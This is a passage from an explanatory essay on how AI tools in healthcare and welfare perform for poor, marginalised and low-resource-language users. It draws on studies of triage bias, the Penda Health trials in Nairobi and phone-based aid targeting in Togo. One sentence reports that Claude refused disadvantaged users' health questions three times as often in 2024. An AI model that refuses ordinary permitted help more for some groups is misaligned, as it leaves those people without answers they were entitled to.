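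Other tests found less sensitivity to spelling. In *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, Joshi (2026) introduced typing errors, sound-alike words and missing words into medical and other texts. Performance improved or fell by less than 5% in 151 of 270 combinations of model, task and type of error, and fell by more than half in 15. Missing words reduced performance most. The results are reassuring about spelling, since even Joshi's mildest setting corrupted the text more than most people's typing does. But the models had to classify texts or answer questions about a medical note, which is easier than deciding whether a patient needs a doctor.

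Software produced the typing errors and anxious tone in these messages, and none of the messages came from the groups they were meant to represent. The experiments can therefore show that wording affects advice, but not how much more often a real patient with limited English gets bad advice.

### Income, housing and status

Researchers can also keep a patient's words the same and change only what the model is told about her circumstances. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes the largest such experiment. Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 versions of the patient's background. Across more than 1.7 million recommendations, the models suggested advanced scans more often for high-income patients, and more often suggested no further tests for low-income patients.

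The models sometimes recommended more care for disadvantaged patients than for others. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that they more often sent homeless and Black patients to urgent care or recommended invasive procedures or mental health assessments. They recommended mental health assessments for some groups of LGBTQIA+ patients six to seven times as often as for other patients. An unnecessary procedure is also an error, and a homeless patient may find it especially hard to recover from. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* found that income, insurance, sex and ethnicity also affected the recommendations of three Chinese models, while education did so less often.

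In another test, a newer model favoured patients of lower status. In *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, Gandhi and Balas (2026) asked a GPT-5 chat model 30,618 times to choose which of two patients should get a scarce service, such as a quick appointment with a specialist. They told it that both patients had the same need, outlook and expected benefit. Each patient would have a 50% chance of being chosen if their circumstances made no difference. A patient in a high-status job had a 30.5% chance against an hourly worker, and a major donor had a 32% chance against a non-donor. A Black patient had a 66% chance against a white patient, and an Indigenous patient had an 81% chance.

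Whether this is an error depends on the moral view. Gandhi and Balas argue that when need and benefit are equal, a change in status should make no difference. A prioritarian could defend choosing the hourly worker over the banker because the worker is worse off. But that argument doesn't support choosing by race when the model has already been given both patients' jobs, and nobody had asked it to apply such a policy. The model also chose whichever patient came first 77% of the time, which no moral view supports.

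In this test the model chooses between two otherwise equal patients, so their status is the most obvious difference, whereas in Omar's it recommends a scan for one patient and may bring in assumptions about what she can afford. An auditor therefore can't predict a model's behaviour in one task from its behaviour in another, or assume that its errors will always hurt the poor.

### Languages with little text

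Language models learn mostly from text on the internet, and many languages have little of it. *Multilingual Performance Biases of Large Language Models in Education* (2025) tested models on several teaching tasks and found that they often did significantly worse in other languages than in English. The gap has narrowed for the most widely spoken languages. In 2025 OpenAI tested GPT-5 on a long multiple-choice exam translated into 14 languages. The model answered about 90% of the questions correctly in French and Arabic, 88% in Swahili and 81% in Yoruba, which tens of millions of people speak, mostly in Nigeria.

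A score of 81% means nearly twice as many errors as a score of 90%. Newer models have probably reduced the gap further, but a translated exam probably understates the gap because the original was American. It can't test whether a model knows which malaria drugs a Nigerian pharmacy sells, or understands how people in Ibadan describe a fever.

### Errors the user cannot catch

Even if a model were equally accurate in every language and for every user, some people would be better able to spot its mistakes. The share of answers that are wrong and go unnoticed is

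uncaught errors = error rate × (1 − share of errors caught).

Suppose an app misreads 5% of medicine labels. If sighted users notice 90% of the mistakes and blind users notice 20%, the rate of uncaught mistakes is 0.5% of labels for sighted users and 4% for blind users. An audit of the app's accuracy would find no difference between the two groups.

These figures are invented, and research on blind users has rarely measured the real ones. In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (2017), Haley MacLeod and colleagues watched six blind or visually impaired people use automatic captions. The participants trusted the captions a lot, and when one didn't fit the rest of a post, they often made up details to explain the mismatch. In a second study, with 100 people, wording that stressed the chance of a mistake made participants more likely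 to doubt a caption.

Newer tools give longer and more accurate descriptions, and blind people have developed ways to check them. Rahaf Alharbi and colleagues interviewed 26 blind people for *Misfitting with AI* (2024). The participants tested the tools to learn where they failed, relied on their other senses, compared devices, and asked sighted people for help with some tasks. This checking takes work that sighted users don't have to do. Comparing two apps helps less if both run on the same model, since they may make the same mistake.

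Whether a language model expresses doubt is a poor guide to which of its answers need checking. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five models 142 factual questions and found that 75% of the wrong answers contained no expression of doubt, such as "I think". Answers that did express doubt were wrong more often, at 64% compared with 40% for the rest. The questions were difficult and a few were faulty, so these are not everyday error rates.

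Sadi and colleagues also removed a crucial detail from each question, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe, for example, became one about the tribe of an unnamed chief. The models asked what the user meant only about a third of the time. When they answered anyway, they were wrong 52% of the time, compared with 39% for the complete questions. This is a particular problem in medicine, where patients often don't know which details matter.

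The Oxford Internet Institute's *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* reports a British trial in which 1,298 adults tried to work out what might be wrong in an invented medical case and what to do about it. Some used one of three chatbots, and the rest used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. The models alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 35%, no better than those without a chatbot. According to the University of Oxford, participants often did not know what information the model needed, and the replies mixed good advice with bad. Tests using exam questions and simulated patients did not predict these failures.

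The chatbots in the trial date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants were members of the public imagining they were ill, and the trial did not compare people who have a doctor with people who don't. A patient with a doctor can show her the chatbot's answer and find out within days that it was wrong, while someone without a doctor may find out only by getting worse.

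For speakers of smaller languages, Wikipedia may be no more reliable than the chatbot whose answer they want to check. Jacob Judah reported in *MIT Technology Review* in 2025 that volunteers working on Wikipedia in four African languages estimated that 40 to 60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations. Models also learn from Wikipedia, so errors in these translations can end up in their later answers. Readers who know only the smaller language can't check those answers against English sources, as bilingual readers can.

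### Who relies on the answers

How much uncaught errors matter depends partly on how many people use chatbots because they can't get other help. Surveys give much more information about who uses chatbots than about what else those people could have done. A 2024 poll by KFF, an American health research organisation, found that about one in six adults asked a chatbot for health information at least once a month, but many of them presumably have a doctor and were just curious.

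In January 2026, OpenAI reported that seven in ten health conversations with ChatGPT took place outside normal clinic hours, and that Americans who live more than half an hour's drive from a hospital sent it nearly 600,000 health messages a week. Both figures suggest that people use ChatGPT when care is hard to reach. But OpenAI has an interest in presenting its product as a remedy for scarce care, and someone who asks about a rash at midnight may be seeing a doctor in the morning. Researchers would need to ask users what they would have done without the chatbot, whether they could have afforded that alternative, and whether anyone checked the chatbot's answer.

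Evidence about harm is scarcer still. *Sense and Sensitivity* reports a "harm rate" for each model, but this counts recommendations that differ from the doctors' judgement, because no real patient followed the advice. Poole-Dayan and colleagues say that measuring effects on actual users was beyond the scope of their work. The Oxford trial did record what people decided to do, but none of them was ill. *AI Triage in Primary Care* discusses software that decides how urgently patients need to be seen. It notes that evaluations of telephone and digital triage suggest worse outcomes for people with low incomes, ethnic minorities and displaced people, but that figures are sparse.

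Without such figures, people can easily mistake a large difference in error rates for a large difference in harm. Claude's refusals in 2024 were three times as common for the least advantaged profile, but a user who is refused at least knows she has no answer yet. A confident wrong answer about a drug dose could do far more damage, even if such answers were equally rare for everyone. A health service that runs its own triage software could link each recommendation to what happened to the patient over the following month, and compare patients who have a regular doctor with those who don't. The company behind a general chatbot would find this harder, because it seldom learns what the user did after getting an answer.

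## When the alternative is no service at all

Someone without a regular doctor has nobody to correct a chatbot's wrong advice, but she may also gain more than most people from correct advice, because nobody else would have given it to her. A system that is clearly worse than a good doctor or caseworker can still be the best help available to her.

The argument from having no other service goes as follows.

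1. Without the system, some people get no help.
2. The system is right often enough to improve their prospects, even after counting the harm its errors do.
3. They are free to ignore it, and nobody loses a service they already had.
4. So banning the system because it is less accurate than a human expert leaves these people worse off and makes nobody better off.

A ban of this kind would hurt only people who already have the least, whereas levelling down at least brings the better off closer to everyone else.

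### Compared with what?

The *baseline problem* is that a system's harm depends on whether we compare it with a perfect service, the service other people get, or no service.

Suppose 1,000 households like those in group C qualify each month for a one-off grant of 300, but the form is so complicated that none of them gets the money without help. Free software fills in the form correctly for 900 of them, and their income that month rises from 750 to 1,050. For the other 100, it makes a mistake that causes the welfare office to stop their usual payment, and their income falls to 450. Households in group A pay human advisers, who make such mistakes for only 2% of their clients, but no adviser works where group C lives.

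| Software compared with | Difference in group C's well-being each month |
|---|---|
| A perfect adviser | 85 lower |
| An adviser like group A's | 68 lower |
| No help | 252 higher |

If a regulator bans every advice service with an error rate above 2%, group A keeps its advisers and group C loses the 252.

The last row is the relevant one for deciding whether to allow the software today. The middle row shows how much more a government could do for group C by paying for advisers, so it matters for what the government owes these households. But "no help" can be misleading. Most people without a doctor have a pharmacist, a relative or a search engine, and in the British trial of medical chatbots, people using a chatbot did no better than people using whatever they normally would. Sometimes the provider also controls what people would have without the software. For example, a ministry that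 closed a clinic last year can't defend its symptom checker by pointing out that the area has no clinic.

The software in this example is acceptable under all three moral views, but by very different margins. The table again uses the square root for prioritarianism and a minimum of 800 for the shortfall measure.

| View | Net benefit over no help | Highest error rate it would accept |
|---|---|---|
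| Aggregate view | 252 | 40% |
| Prioritarianism | 126 | 30% |
| Sufficientarianism, shortfall | 7 | 11% |

The shortfall measure is the strictest because it counts all of each loss but only the first 50 of each grant, which brings a household up to 800. Maximin would rule out the software because it leaves 100 households poorer than anyone would have been without it. A contractualist who judges by results would also reject it, because each of those 100 households loses more (0.51) than any of the 900 gains (0.34).

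These disagreements disappear if a mistake on the form only means that the household doesn't get the grant. Nobody would then be worse off than before, so every view would accept the software at almost any error rate. The welfare office could ensure this by continuing the household's usual payment while it investigates the mistake.

### Adding, replacing and controlling access

The argument that a flawed service is better than none is strong for systems that add an option. GeekWire's *PATH launches landmark AI study in Africa* mentions a trial by the global health organisation PATH of a toll-free hotline in Nigeria. A caller who distrusts the hotline can hang up and go wherever she would have gone without it. She could still be worse off if its reassurance kept her from walking to a clinic, so someone has to check whether callers skip visits they would otherwise have made.

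When a system replaces a service, the first step fails. If advisers did work in group C's area and the council closed their office to pay for the software, the households would lose 68 units a month instead of gaining 252. The council could not then say that the software was better than nothing, but it could still defend the change if it spent the savings on something that helped the households more.

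The argument is also weak for systems that control access to a benefit, such as the welfare office's automated check. Households in group C have no other source for the benefit, but the check doesn't supply it, and without the check they would all keep their payments. Their lack of alternatives is a reason for the office to take more care.

Aid programmes are harder to classify. If the money can't reach everyone, the agency needs some rule for choosing who gets it, and the fair comparison is with the other rules it could use.

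### A second opinion in Nairobi

The best evidence on AI in understaffed clinics comes from Penda Health, a network of low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has completed three years of medical training and a supervised internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officer's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal brings up a warning that the officer has to acknowledge before continuing, but the officer still makes all the decisions.

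Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to 15 clinics, where Penda had given the tool to a randomly chosen half of the officers. Physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. Officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that about 35% of visits without the tool had a diagnostic error, compared with 29% of visits with it, and that about 57% had a treatment error, compared with 49%. Errors were therefore common even with the tool, though the exact rates are uncertain because the physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error.

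Patients whose officer had the tool did not clearly recover more often. Eight days later, 3.8% of them said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. Of those who received inappropriate medicines, 8% sought care elsewhere, compared with 12% of those who received only appropriate ones, so a patient who doesn't complain or go elsewhere may still have had poor treatment. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

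A more rigorous trial followed almost at once, funded by the Gates Foundation, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimate favoured the tool, but chance could explain that too. The results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

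Reviewers who read 2,000 records were more likely to find the officer's diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had used the tool. Other experts examined 1,000 of the red warnings and judged about 4% of them unsafe or inappropriate. They found no serious harm caused by the tool, but Agweyu and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to detect rare harms. Detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would probably take more than 100,000 patients.

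Rare benefits are just as hard to detect. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant. She credits AI Consult with leading her to refer the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. "That child would have just gone home," she says. One such case could matter more than many tidier treatment plans, but a single story isn't enough to tell how often the tool helps in this way or how often it misleads an officer.

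Neither study tested AI against no care, because every patient saw a clinical officer. They support the narrower claim that a tool costing about four US cents per patient can improve the decisions of overstretched staff, but there is no proof yet that more patients get well. Even that improvement depended on staff acting on the tool's warnings. In the first study, officers initially left serious warnings unresolved in 35 to 40% of visits. This fell to 20% only after Penda fixed technical problems and began coaching them. A clinic with worse management has more errors to prevent, but it may also be less able to get its staff to use the tool. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one might do better.

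Agweyu and colleagues also cite an estimate that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries are among people who had reached the health system. Getting some care is not enough to protect them, so a new service has to be good as well as available.

### Choosing who gets cash in Togo

In 2020 the government of Togo wanted to extend Novissi, its pandemic cash programme, to the rural poor. It had no register of household incomes and could afford to pay only 29% of the people who registered in the 100 poorest cantons (the country's smallest administrative districts). Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) helped to develop a way to choose recipients, which they describe in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*. They surveyed several thousand phone users about their living conditions and trained software to predict poverty from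 records of phone use. The programme then paid the people with the lowest predicted consumption.

They compared the share of the poorest 29% that this method and others would each miss, first in the actual rural programme and then in a simulated national one.

| Method | Missed, rural programme | Missed, national simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Phone data and machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Poorest occupations | 59% | 48% |
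| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |
| Informal workers (Novissi's first rule) | 78% | 76% |
| Proxy-means test with a full register | no data | 37% |

The software failed more than half of the poorest people, but it was the best option Togo had for the rural programme. If the country had already had a good register of households, using phone data instead would probably have been a mistake. The rural figures are less certain because the survey could not measure consumption and used a proxy-means test to judge who was poor.

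Aiken and colleagues found that the software was not systematically more likely to miss poor women than poor men, but they tested only households with phones. Novissi sent its payments by phone, and in the rural areas the researchers surveyed in 2018 and 2019, only 33% of women owned one, compared with 71% of men. Families could share a handset if each person had a SIM card, which reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. An audit of the software alone would have missed the women excluded because they lacked access to a phone.

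The payments themselves did some good. *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial among 49,083 people the software had selected. A random 27,673 of them immediately began receiving five monthly payments of about $13 to $15.50, and the rest received the same total later. Before the second group got anything, the researchers surveyed 9,511 people from both groups. Those already paid scored 0.06 standard deviations higher on food security, 0.07 higher on mental health and 0.04 higher on their rating of their own economic position. These effects are small but unlikely to be due to chance. The money therefore helped people the software found, but the trial did not include the people it missed. The researchers could not detect the improvement from phone records alone, so an agency that uses such records to choose recipients still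 needs surveys to learn whether its aid works.

A later comparison was less favourable to phone data. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) tested several methods on about 5,000 households in southern Bangladesh, where a programme aimed to pay the poorest 21%. A proxy-means test identified 52% of these households, phone data identified 32%, and meetings at which neighbours ranked one another identified 26%. Random choice would have identified 21%.

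Phone data can still do more good if it leaves more money to give away. Suppose screening by phone costs almost nothing and the agency cares only about how much money reaches the poorest 21%. With these figures, the proxy-means test is better unless its surveys use more than about 38% of the budget. Aiken and colleagues use a utility function instead of this rule and estimate that phone data would be the best choice for up to 30% of countries' social assistance programmes, mainly those that screen many households and have little to give each one.

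### A double standard for the poor

The argument seems to let a government offer its poorest citizens a service that richer people would refuse. In the example, group A's advisers make mistakes for 2% of their clients, and group C's software makes them for 10%. If a 10% error rate is too high for group A, why is it acceptable for group C?

A defender can reply that the rule is the same for both groups. It compares the service with the best alternative open to the person, and it allows different error rates because the alternatives differ. Insisting on equal rates can also harm the people it is meant to protect, as Chohlas-Wood and colleagues show with diabetes screening. In their example, patients benefit from screening if their risk is above 1.5%. A clinic that uses this threshold misses 1.7% of white patients with diabetes and less than 0.1% of Asian patients with diabetes. To miss 0.7%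 of both, it would have to screen white patients with a risk as low as 0.9%, many of whom would lose more than they gained. It would also have to refuse Asian patients with a risk of up to 2.5%, many of whom would benefit from the test.

This is a good reply to a regulator who wants to ban the software, but a poor one to a household that asks why it has no adviser. If the government could afford advisers for group C and spends the money elsewhere, it is responsible for the gap between the alternatives. The lack of an alternative also justifies only the problems it makes unavoidable. Group C may have to accept more errors for now, but it doesn't have to accept secrecy about the error rate or a complaints line that nobody answers.

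### Crowding out something better

Once the software is in place, the government may feel less pressure to hire advisers. Critics can accept that the software is better than nothing this year and still oppose it because it may keep group C from getting something better later.

Whether the critics are right depends on how long the software delays the advisers. Suppose advisers would arrive in a year if the regulator banned the software. Allowing it gives group C 252 units of well-being a month for that year, or about 3,020 in total. For every further month without advisers, the group loses 68 units. On the aggregate view, the software therefore does more good than harm unless it delays the advisers by more than about 45 months. That is a long time, but governments have left temporary arrangements in place for longer. If the software were barely better than no help, even a short delay would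 make it do more harm than good.

The Kenyan and Togolese studies don't show how often such delays happen. Aiken and colleagues do recognize the danger in Togo, and say that phone data should supplement traditional methods rather than replace them. AI Consult doesn't make staff unnecessary, since a trained officer must still examine the patient and act on the warning.

Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, show that when software strictly ranks people for scarce services such as housing, the gaps between groups can widen as the budget shrinks, even if officials treat everyone in the same priority class alike. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people need housing, and the top priority class contains 200 people from the first group and 100 from the second. With 1,150 places, everyone in the top class gets one and half of the others do, so 60% of the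 first group and 55% of the second find housing. If the city cuts the places to 300, they all go to the top class. The figures fall to 20% and 10%, which makes someone in the first group twice as likely to be housed as someone in the second.

The gap may be justified if the first group has more urgent cases. But the software is the same in both years, and making it more accurate could not restore the 850 lost places. Moon and Guha therefore warn against assuming that an efficient algorithm lets an agency do "more with less".

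Refusing a useful tool is an unreliable way to get a better service, because the government may spend the money saved on something else. It could instead approve the software for two years, publish how many people still lack an adviser, and set aside the savings to hire advisers. If it won't commit to anything like this, the critics' prediction becomes more believable.

### Consent without a real choice

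Developers sometimes answer complaints about errors by pointing out that users agreed to the terms. When a user has no alternative, her agreement shows only that she thought the service was better than nothing, and she might have accepted almost any terms.

The studies in Kenya and Bangladesh show how much it matters what people lose by refusing consent. Penda's patients could withhold permission for research use of their records and still see a clinical officer, and in the first study about 22% of otherwise eligible visits had no such permission. In the Bangladesh comparison, Aiken and colleagues asked households for consent before using their phone records. In their simulations, any household the method could not rank, including one that refused, was last in line for the money. Under that rule in a real programme, hungry people would have to choose between keeping their phone records private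 and improving their chance of getting cash.

The argument for using an AI system where there is no other service depends on whether people are better off with it, not on whether they consented. They can be better off even if they had no real choice. Doctors treat unconscious patients for the same kind of reason. So the weakness of consent given without alternatives is no reason to withhold a system that helps people, though such consent is too weak to excuse a harmful system.

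It does limit what a provider may ask in return. The advice software helps group C just as much if the household keeps its right to compensation for mistakes, so a clause that waives this right needs some other justification, and the household's agreement is not enough. A programme like Novissi could let people who object to the use of their phone records apply through a short interview instead. Interviews would cost money that could otherwise go to recipients, but only people who asked would need one, and those who still used the phone method would have chosen it.
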